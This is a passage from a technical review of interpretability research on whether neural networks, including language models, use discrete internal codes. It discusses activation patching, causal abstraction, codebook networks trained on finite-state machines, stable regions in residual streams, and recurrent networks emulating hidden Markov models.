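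Code swaps are less prone to this problem than patches along a direction found by search. If a unit has the same output for every input, it has the same value in all prototypes, so the difference between two prototypes can't activate it. In the three-unit network, a code swap would change h1 and h3 together and leave h2 at zero. For other interventions, it is useful to compare the result with that of replacing the whole component. If changing part of a component alters the output but replacing the whole component doesn't, the change has probably acted through a route that ordinary inputs don't use.

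### Causal abstraction

An interchange intervention is activation patching combined with a hypothesis about what the patch should do. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the network might implement and a map from the network's hidden states to the values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the hidden states have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the variables. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

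*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of short vectors. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one pair matches. One possible algorithm first checks whether the left pair matches, then compares that result with whether the right pair matches. The network should answer "true" both for a first input where both pairs match and for a second where neither does. If the researcher copies only the left pair's variable from the second input into the first, the algorithm predicts "false", because now only the right pair counts as matching. A patch that only carried over the second input's answer would give "true", so success on such cases is much better evidence than success from swapping whole vectors.

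In these terms, a functional code is an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the pattern c. The input determines c, c determines the prediction, and the code map translates between the layer's activations and c. With a single variable and a whole-layer swap, interchange intervention accuracy equals fidelity. The claim is easier to test if a layer holds several codes. A researcher could replace some of the nine symbols in one of Lee and Vijayan's image regions, keep the rest, and check whether the network's answer changes as expected from the new combination.

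A variable may be spread over many units. Distributed alignment search handles this by learning a rotation of the activation space, swapping some of the rotated coordinates between two inputs, and then undoing the rotation. It chooses the rotation that makes the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, so the search optimises the success of the interventions.

Sutter and colleagues prove that when the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves the task counts as an abstraction of the network, so finding such a map does not show which algorithm the network uses. Their theorem assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, that every input has its own activation vector in each layer, and that some vector in each layer produces each possible output. Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify which input a vector came from, then translate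 each intervention into a vector that makes the later layers give the required answer.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this is a practical problem too. With flexible maps, they reached over 80% accuracy on a small network with random weights. In Pythia language models given the same kind of sentence about two names, the maps matched an algorithm perfectly even when the weights were random and the models couldn't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map worked at every stage of training, even before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely. The researchers find this suggestive, but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps because of it.

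However, the flexible maps had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training, so they had memorised how to get the right outputs for familiar names.

Every classifier has some code map with perfect fidelity, and Sutter and colleagues show that interventions have the same problem as recordings. Anyone who tunes a code map until code swaps succeed should therefore test it on new inputs and repeat the search on a network with random weights.

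### Activity that drives the output

Ablating units one at a time is slow, and the results depend on which other units are active. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how much each unit contributes to the output. The simplest version multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output score changes as that activation changes. At x = 1.5, the toy network's three units output 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The gradients are the units' weights in the score, 1, −1 and 0, so the first two units contribute 1.5 and −0.5, and the third contributes nothing even though it is active.

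Melander and colleagues did this for the image classifier ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using a method that averages the gradient over ten steps between a baseline and the input. At every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels (feature maps) than activity was. Some active channels also counted against the predicted class, which activations alone can't show because a ReLU unit's output is never negative.

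They then used a sparse autoencoder to summarise the contributions as modes, combinations of channels that recur across images, and did the same for the activations. In the middle layers, the contribution modes matched the classes more closely than the activation modes did. To test the modes, they ablated the leading channels of the mode that best matched a class, or kept only those channels. Ablating 2% of the channels for the "black widow" class greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the classes they sampled, contribution modes identified the important channels more reliably than activation modes did.

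This is direct evidence that the most visible patterns in the activations aren't the best guide to what drives the output. It doesn't support discrete codes, since several modes can be active for one image. Clustering the contributions wouldn't establish them either, because Melander and colleagues measure contributions to the highest score, and which score is highest changes abruptly at a decision boundary. Suppose the toy network had two output scores, h1 for A and h2 for B. At x = 0.99 the network would predict B, with contributions of 0 and 1.01. At x = 1.01 it would predict A, with contributions of 1.01 and 0. The activation vectors are almost identical, but the contribution vectors are far apart. Contributions would therefore fall into separate groups even in a network whose hidden layer varied smoothly.

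Another intervention changes how a network organises its hidden layer during training. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks on MNIST with an extra penalty that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. The neurons, which had formed a continuum, separated into clusters, while accuracy stayed near 98.5%. The clustered networks used more class-specific pathways, and their accuracy on heavily blurred digits was 28.2%, compared with 31.8% for networks trained without the penalty. Clustering therefore made little difference to ordinary accuracy, but it may still have changed individual predictions, since two networks that are each wrong on 1.5% of images can disagree on up to 3% of them.

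These are groups of neurons, not clusters of inputs. Bertram and colleagues also compared the networks using RSA and CKA, two standard measures of how similarly networks arrange the same inputs, and found no significant change in either. RSA compares the distances between inputs, and k-means also relies on those distances, so the clusters of inputs probably changed little. The equivalent experiment for hidden patterns would push the activation vectors of different inputs together or apart during training while holding accuracy steady, then run code swaps on the resulting network.

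### Stable regions in language models

With a discrete code, the output should jump at the boundaries between states and vary little elsewhere. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for this in ordinary language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They ran a model on two prompts and recorded the vectors A and B at the last word position after the first layer. They then moved from A to B in small steps, inserting each intermediate vector into the run on the first prompt and measuring how far the final activations had moved:

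d(α) = |F(A + α(B − A)) − F(A)|

F stands for the rest of the model, and α rises from 0 to 1. If the model responds in proportion to the change, plotting its score against α gives a straight line. The toy network does this between x = −1 and x = 3, where its score is 6α − 3. Discrete states would instead give a flat stretch, a jump and another flat stretch.

Janiak and colleagues found the flat stretches, which they call stable regions, and the jump between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". The difference between the scores for the two most likely next words changed in a similar way, so the jump also appeared in the model's output. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became sharper with training and in larger models. Training seems to produce these boundaries, whereas the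 clusters also appear in random networks.

The regions are also much coarser than on/off patterns. In a 500-million-parameter model, a path between two prompts typically crossed one region boundary, while hundreds or thousands of last-layer gates (units whose sign can be read as on or off) changed sign. Most differences between on/off patterns therefore have little effect on the output on their own.

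It is less clear what the regions stand for. Pairs of prompts that gave nearly straight lines consistently ended in the same word piece, even when the rest of the text was quite different, while pairs that gave sharp jumps ended in different ones. The vector after a single layer probably contains mostly information about the current word piece, so these regions may be codes for the word piece the model has just read. Janiak and colleagues found a smoother jump when they intervened after the seventh layer of one model. They also scaled each curve by its own total change, so a straight line alone doesn't show that two prompts share a region where the output hardly changes.

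Janiak and colleagues didn't see the same behaviour in Gemma models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used a different method in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* and found flat stretches in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. They rotated an activation vector towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and recorded the angle at which the output began to respond strongly.

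They compared directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two. Each concept direction was the average difference between prompts that differed only in that concept. Mixtures had to go further than single concepts to leave the flat stretch, whereas the distances would be the same if only the size of a change mattered. They describe the effect with an exponent p, which is 2 if no direction is special. It was about 2.3 for concept directions, and about 2 for both random directions and the main directions of variation in the activations.

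The effect is consistent but small. With two equally sensitive directions and p = 2.3, an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than either direction alone. The effect also suggests that each vector doesn't have a single label. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the flat stretches as error correction that suppresses noise but not changes along feature directions. Several features can be present at once, so there can be flat stretches even if the activations don't fall into a short list of mutually exclusive states.

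Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested whether separate regions exist specifically around real activations. They moved along a circle through two activation vectors and measured how quickly the output of the next few layers changed. The output usually had a stretch of rapid change between two real vectors, but usually not between two artificial vectors drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. These stretches mark boundaries in how the layers respond, so they can't be a by-product of a clustering algorithm.

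Many of the artificial vectors shrank as they passed through a layer, whereas real ones grew, but after more layers they behaved increasingly like real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction too. If they are right, later layers can also undo part of other interventions, so an unchanged prediction after a code swap doesn't prove that the network makes no use of the pattern.

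Their experiment with languages uses the formula for a code swap, but with known languages in place of clusters. They averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 16 over Wikipedia pages in English and in Chinese, and added the difference to activations from English text. They also tried an adaptive version, which chooses the length of each shift so that it ends where the output of the next layers is least sensitive to further change. The table shows how often the most likely next word piece was Chinese and how often it was in another script. The remaining pieces, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

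| Length of the shift | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: other | Other web text: Chinese | Other web text: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the averages | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed length | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each case | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The swap usually changes the prediction to the new language, as the first half of the paired test requires. Only the adaptive version tests for discrete regions, because it uses their location. It beats the best fixed length by one percentage point on Wikipedia and three on other text. Both gains are statistically significant, but most of the effect comes from the direction of the shift, and a continuous account of the layer would explain that equally well. All four rows use the same direction, so the comparison doesn't include a random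 displacement of equal length.

The language patterns are also at best a partial code for the prediction. Whether an activation lies in the English or Chinese region influences the script of the next word piece, but the choice of word depends on finer detail in the vector. Two English activations can lead to different next words, so exchanging them would often change the word while keeping the language.

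## What do networks show when the true discrete states are known?

The swap from English to Chinese activations was easy to check, because anyone can see which script the next word piece is in. Most hidden patterns can't be checked this way, because nobody knows which internal states a network trained on photographs or web text should have. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the training data from a machine with a known list of states. They can then compare the network's patterns with those states and test whether swapping patterns makes the network behave as if the machine were in a different state.

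### Training a network to use codes

Tamkin and colleagues built a task of this kind to test their codebook networks. The data come from a finite-state machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, the machine moves to one of ten others with equal probability. The network, a small transformer with four layers, receives a run such as 18, 00, 39 as single digits: 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. Neither digit of a pair identifies the state alone, so the network has to combine them to predict what follows.

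As before, each codebook replaces the activation vector a with the sum of the k codes c_i that have the highest cosine similarity to it:

sim(a, c_i) = a · c_i / (|a| |c_i|)

In the toy network, x = 0.5 gives the activation vector (0.5, 1.5). Its similarity to the code (0, 2) is 0.95 and its similarity to the code (2, 0) is 0.32, so with k = 1 the later layers receive (0, 2).

Training minimises a combination of two losses:

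L = L_LM + λ · L_MSE

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which is low when the network gives the actual next token a high probability. L_MSE is the mean squared difference between a codebook's output and its input. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without L_MSE the codes often grew during training and made it unstable. Tamkin and colleagues set λ to 1. They let L_MSE adjust only the codes and found that this restriction mattered for preserving the network's abilities. In the toy example, L_MSE is 0.25 and pulls the code (0, 2) towards the activation (0.5, 1.5), but not the activation towards the code.

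Choosing a code also makes gradient-based training difficult. A tiny change in the activation vector usually leaves the chosen code the same, so the gradient through the choice is zero. The straight-through estimator avoids this by ignoring the choice when it computes gradients. Only the chosen codes receive a gradient. In its standard form, the estimator gives the earlier layers the same gradient as if the codebook had passed their output on unchanged.

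### How well the codes match the states

Tamkin and colleagues trained several versions of the network, with codebooks on just the attention heads (which bring in information from earlier positions) or on the MLP blocks as well. A transition is valid if the machine allows it. A next state picked at random would be valid 10% of the time.

| Codebooks on | Codes chosen at a time | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
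|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention | 1 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

Next-digit accuracy hardly varies, because the machine moves at random and even a perfect network would often guess wrong. The share of valid transitions is more informative.

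Tamkin and colleagues went on to analyse the network with 63.65% valid transitions, which is also the most strictly discrete. Each of its blocks adds a vector from a finite list to the running total, so the total can take only finitely many values. The better-performing versions are less constrained. When only attention has codebooks, the MLP blocks can still add any vector. An MLP codebook that selects 128 codes from 20,000 can pass on about 1,100 bits, more than half of the 2,048 bits in a vector of 128 sixteen-bit numbers; a single code from a codebook of 10,000 carries at most 14 bits.

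In the last three MLP layers of the strict network, Tamkin and colleagues found codes that activate on the second digit of a particular state. They measured each code's precision, the share of its activations that occur in the right state. They compared each code with the neuron that detected the same state most precisely, using a threshold at which the neuron caught the same share of the state's occurrences as the code. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons.

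Single neurons are a weak baseline, however, because an MLP layer has only 128 of them. There are 100 states to distinguish, plus 686 combinations of a state and the digit that follows it, and many of these combinations also have their own codes. A probe that combined all 128 neurons would be a fairer comparison and might identify the states just as well without a codebook.

Some codes also cover several states, especially in later layers. States that share a code tend to have similar probabilities for the next digit, so the code can still be useful for predicting that digit even though it doesn't distinguish all the machine's states. Merging states in the last layer does almost no harm, because that layer's output affects only the next digit's prediction, and later positions can still get the state from earlier layers.

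### Swapping one state for another

To test whether the network uses the codes, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active code with the code for a different state and recomputed the rest of the run. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the resulting next-digit probabilities and those for the new state. This divergence is zero for identical distributions, and they scaled it to equal 1 before the swap.

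Over 500 random transitions, swapping the state codes across the MLP layers moved the probabilities most of the way to the new state's distribution. Swapping codes for a state plus a digit made them almost identical to that distribution. Swapping the codes in one MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect.

This is strong evidence that the network uses the codes. Merely disrupting the network could change its prediction, but would be unlikely to produce the right probabilities for a state the researchers had picked. The result also can't depend on finer detail within a pattern, because the codebook removes that detail.

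The state codes therefore pass the tests of recurrence, information and intervention. Swapping the code in only one layer leaves most of the prediction unchanged, so the codes come close to sufficiency only when those in several layers act together. On the comparison test, they do better than single neurons but have not been compared with a good continuous description.

### Why this doesn't settle the matter for ordinary networks

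Training forced these networks to use codes, so their success shows that a transformer can run on codes, but not that ordinary transformers do. In its account of the work, Stanford AI Lab likewise suggests only that a transformer's computation may be sparse and discrete "given the right architecture and training setup".

In one control experiment, Tamkin and colleagues froze the original network's weights, added codebooks to its attention heads, and trained only the codebooks. If each head already had a small set of states, and variation within a state made no difference, replacing its output with a suitable code should do little harm. But the share of valid transitions fell from 96.39% to 58.48%, and to 43.44% when they trained the codebooks only to reproduce the frozen network's activations.

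This is evidence that the original network relied on detail that the codes left out, but it isn't conclusive. Tamkin and colleagues did not tune these versions exhaustively, and small errors can build up over four layers. Their codes also have fixed lengths, so a network that used one direction at two strengths would need two codes, which cosine similarity would score identically. A different code map might do better on the same frozen network.

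Training everything together from random weights gave 52.35%. The successful codebook network therefore seems to have needed a continuous network to start from, at least with these training settings.

Natural text has no list of true states, but researchers can still test codes by how they affect the output. In the 410-million-parameter language model, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that stayed active through much of a passage and seemed to track its topic. When they activated one football code in each codebook that had one, the share of generated texts about football rose from 7.5% to 47.5%. Replacing all eight active codes with copies of the football code raised it to 95%. In the version published in 2024, they also report steering the gender of pronouns.

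Texts were classified as being about football by a search for words such as "soccer", "goal" and "league", so the measure reflects vocabulary more than meaning. Still, the codes clearly influence what the model writes, though they are only partial codes because a topic leaves most of the choice of the next word open.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) learns a codebook for word pieces inside existing language models and checks whether each code goes with one label. Across twelve combinations of model and data set, label purity was between 0.60 and 0.76, above the random baseline. In film reviews, the word "entertainment" received one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. The first code was 91% pure for the negative class, and the second was 97% pure for the positive class.

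That example is useful because a code for the word alone would have been the same in both reviews. In Heap and colleagues' random transformers, features mostly responded to one or a few word pieces, so dependence on context is a better sign of learned structure. Label purity still shows only that the codes correlate with the reviews' labels, not that the model uses the codes to classify the review.

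In other recent systems, the discrete states are part of the design. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the language model T5 in which the decoder receives only the codebook vector nearest to each of the encoder's outputs. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a system that turns rendered reasoning steps into a sequence of codes. The system adds random noise to each vector before choosing the nearest code, which helps it use more of the codebook. Early in training, its decoder receives both the continuous vectors and the codes, but after training has converged it receives only the codes.

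A decoder with no other input has to use the codes, so use is easy to establish in such systems.

### Recurrent networks that imitate random machines

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, kept the known states but left the network's activations continuous. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few states, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. Torre and colleagues trained recurrent networks to produce sequences with the same statistics as those from hidden Markov models. The networks they analysed had 150 ReLU units and received only random noise as input.

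Without noise, the activations of a network that imitates a two-state model always settled at a single point, although one might expect two, one for each state. With noise, the activations travelled around a closed loop, lingering in regions that each favoured a different symbol and moving quickly between them.

Torre and colleagues divided the loop into slow regions, where the favoured symbol lasted more than eight steps on average, and fast stretches, where it averaged fewer than two. Other cut-offs were possible, but the regions also differed in how they responded to noise. Runs that started from the same point in a slow region with different noise spread apart, and only some of them left the region. Runs that started from the same point in a fast stretch all continued towards the next slow region in nearly the same way.

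The number of slow regions did not follow the number of true states. In one series, the target models had two to five states arranged in a row. The state at one end mostly produced symbol 1, the one at the other end mostly produced symbol 3, and any in between produced mixtures. The networks trained on three, four or five states formed no extra slow regions. They captured the mixtures through how the output weights lined up with the loop.

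The design of the series helps to explain this. As the models go from clearly discrete to what Torre and colleagues call quasi-continuous, their states become very brief. The two-state model stays in its current state 95% of the time. In the five-state model, the chance of moving to any given neighbour is 0.05^(1/4), or about 47%. A state in the middle has two neighbours, so the model stays there only about 5% of the time. A network gains little from developing a region where its activations linger for a state that usually lasts one step.

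Running k-means with K = 5 on that network would still return five clusters, even though the network does not have five separate regions. A researcher who knew the target had five states might take the match as confirmation.

Knowing the target's states is also a weaker check here than in the 100-state task. The network produces its own random sequence, so its activation vector at each step has no true state to be compared with. Torre and colleagues could compare only overall statistics, such as how often one symbol follows another, and a model with fewer states might match those nearly as well.

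In the network trained on two states, two groups of three units start the moves between slow regions, one group for each direction. Setting these "kick neurons" to zero kept the activations in their current region, and doubling their output made the activations overshoot the next one. Changing other units, as a control, did not disrupt the switching. These experiments show which units trigger a move. They did not include a code swap, which would mean placing the activations in the other region and checking whether the symbols change to match.

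The slow regions recur and carry information about the output, but the intervention test is still unresolved. They don't pass the sufficiency test, because the symbol probabilities also depend on the position along the loop. For the networks trained on three to five states in a row, a continuous description fits better than one state per region. The slow regions are still a finding, because the architecture didn't require them.

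### Encouraging clusters, then splitting them

Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, use recurrent networks to build discrete machines for practical work. A finite-state transducer reads a string one symbol at a time and writes another, for instance turning "run" plus a marker for the third person into "runs". Their method has five main steps:

1. Align the symbols of each input string with those of its output.
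2. Train a recurrent network to predict the next piece of output from its activation vector and the next input symbol.
3. Record the activation vectors for the training strings and for additional artificial strings.
4. Cluster the vectors with k-means, and treat each cluster as a state.
5. Draw the transitions between clusters, and split any cluster whose transitions conflict.

The training loss includes a penalty on the spectral norm of the weight matrices, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A low norm keeps nearby activation vectors close as the network reads more symbols. Ginn and colleagues hoped this would make the network behave like a finite-state machine, and they found that extraction became more robust.

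The penalty also makes the clusters harder to interpret. It encourages the same contraction that led Tiňo and colleagues' untrained networks to group sequences by their recent symbols, so some of the clusters could come from the penalty and the input strings, regardless of what the network learned about the task.

The splitting step deals with part of Kolen's objection that vectors in one cluster may have different futures. Suppose that when the network reads the letter t, 40 vectors in a cluster lead to one state and 30 lead to another. A deterministic machine can't have both transitions from the same state, so the method trains a classifier to separate the two groups and makes each group a state. It deletes conflicting transitions that are rarer than a threshold. Finally, it merges states that behave identically.

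Splitting can't help when the network lacks the information it needs. The letter c sounds different in "cat" and "cent", but a network that reads from left to right has seen nothing to distinguish them when it reaches the c. This may be why the method did much worse at turning spelling into pronunciation than at inflecting words, where the grammatical markers come first. Its pronunciation accuracy ranged from 5.7% for Korean to 59.8% for Romanian. On inflection, it matched a hand-written transducer for Cebuano, at 86.5%, but reached only 38.3% for Tagalog, where the hand-written transducer reached 77.8%.

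These accuracies are measured against the correct output, not the network's predictions. The method also takes the outputs for the training strings from the data, so the transducer partly describes the data set. Its success on new words suggests that the states recur and are informative, but doesn't measure how closely the network's predictions follow them. Each pair of state and input symbol leads to one output in the transducer, so sufficiency holds there by construction. It may not hold for the network, because the method discards the network's rarer conflicting transitions.

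Ginn and colleagues did not need to swap codes for their purpose, so their work doesn't include the intervention test. Their transducers usually performed better than those from older algorithms that merge states without a neural network. The network's activations are therefore a useful guide to states, but this result doesn't rule out a continuous account of the same network. The discreteness is partly encouraged in training and partly imposed afterwards.

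It is unclear how much the training objective contributes to well-separated states. Ginn and colleagues expected that the network would need to be trained to predict each piece of output. They compared this objective with two others, recognising valid pairs of strings and predicting the next aligned pair, and found no clear trend.

The hand-written machines offer a rough substitute for known states. The Cebuano transducer from the network has 280 states, while the hand-written one has 30 and is equally accurate. The method had already merged states that behave identically, so the extra states must record differences in how or when the machine produces output. The expert who wrote the smaller machine did without most of them.

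### Reading codes from the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on logical formulas, where the correct intermediate steps are known exactly. A typical formula has eight pairs of variables, such as x3 and x11, and is true if both variables in any pair are 1. In their paper, a code is a set of units rather than a label for an input, and several codes can be active at once.

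In one network with 16 hidden units, the code for "x3 and x11" consists of six units. Each has positive weights from both inputs and a positive weight to the output, and computes approximately

ReLU(x3 + x11 − b)

With b = 1, this is above zero only when both inputs are 1. The code for "x9 and x13" has four units, two of which also belong to the code for "x3 and x11". A pair can be identified from its full set of units, but not from either shared unit alone.

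Adler and colleagues had chosen the formulas, so they could check their reading of the weights. They ignored the signs and matched each input with the other input whose weights to the hidden units correlated most closely with its own. This almost always recovered the whole formula when the networks had enough training data.

They also tested whether such codes appear more often than chance would produce, and whether the network depends on them. The networks had 32 inputs and 32 hidden units, and there were 32 clauses, each joining four inputs. About half of the hidden units have positive output weights, and about half of those units' input weights are positive, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 positive weights. A unit uses four of them to code for a clause, so there are enough for 64 codes, or two per clause. The trained networks reached about two. Random signs would give about one, since each of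 the 16 units with positive output weights has a 1 in 16 chance of having positive weights for all four inputs of a given clause.

As the formula gained clauses, training errors began to build up when the average fell below a threshold between 1.5 and 2. This happened in networks of three sizes. The pattern is good evidence that the codes matter, although the harder formula could have caused both the errors and the shortage of codes.

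The most direct test of the codes used a simple pattern-matching task. The network learned only to answer yes or no to whether a string of 128 zeros and ones contains four ones in a row. Adler and colleagues looked for hidden units with a positive output weight and four consecutive positive input weights, and found about 13 for each possible starting position. They then tried to infer from these units' activations where the runs of four ones were.

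Over 50 training runs, the codes gave exactly the right set of positions for 82.63% of inputs. About half of the inputs had no run of four, so the right answer for them was an empty set, and the codes wrongly indicated a run in 6.82% of these. The codes therefore gave the exact positions for about 72% of the inputs that did contain a run of four, even though the network never had to output this information.

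On the yes-or-no question, decoding from the codes missed 7.66% of the runs, compared with 1.65% for the network itself. The difference is understandable because the decoding ignores units with negative output weights, which count as evidence against a run. The codes recur and are informative, but they are not sufficient to determine the network's prediction.

Requiring a positive output weight rules out units like the idle one in the toy network, whose output weight is zero. Weights can therefore provide evidence of use that recordings can't. This evidence is weaker than an intervention test, because a unit with a positive weight may still make little difference to the answer. An intervention test would change the units of one code and check whether the network responds as if that run were absent. The codes are more common than random weights would produce, but the activations are still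 graded, and decoding them depends on a threshold for their size.

Training produced these codes without a codebook or a penalty favouring them. However, much of the discreteness came from the task, because every input is 0 or 1 and the correct answer is a logical formula.

A network trained on a known formula may compute a different but equivalent one. Adler and colleagues trained a network on a formula that is true when at least one input in every pair is 1. They expected its hidden layer to detect pairs with at least one 1. Most of the hidden units instead detected pairs in which both inputs were 0, and their activation counted as evidence that the formula was false. Both methods give the same answer for every input, so a researcher who looked only for the expected intermediate states would have missed the ones the network had learned.
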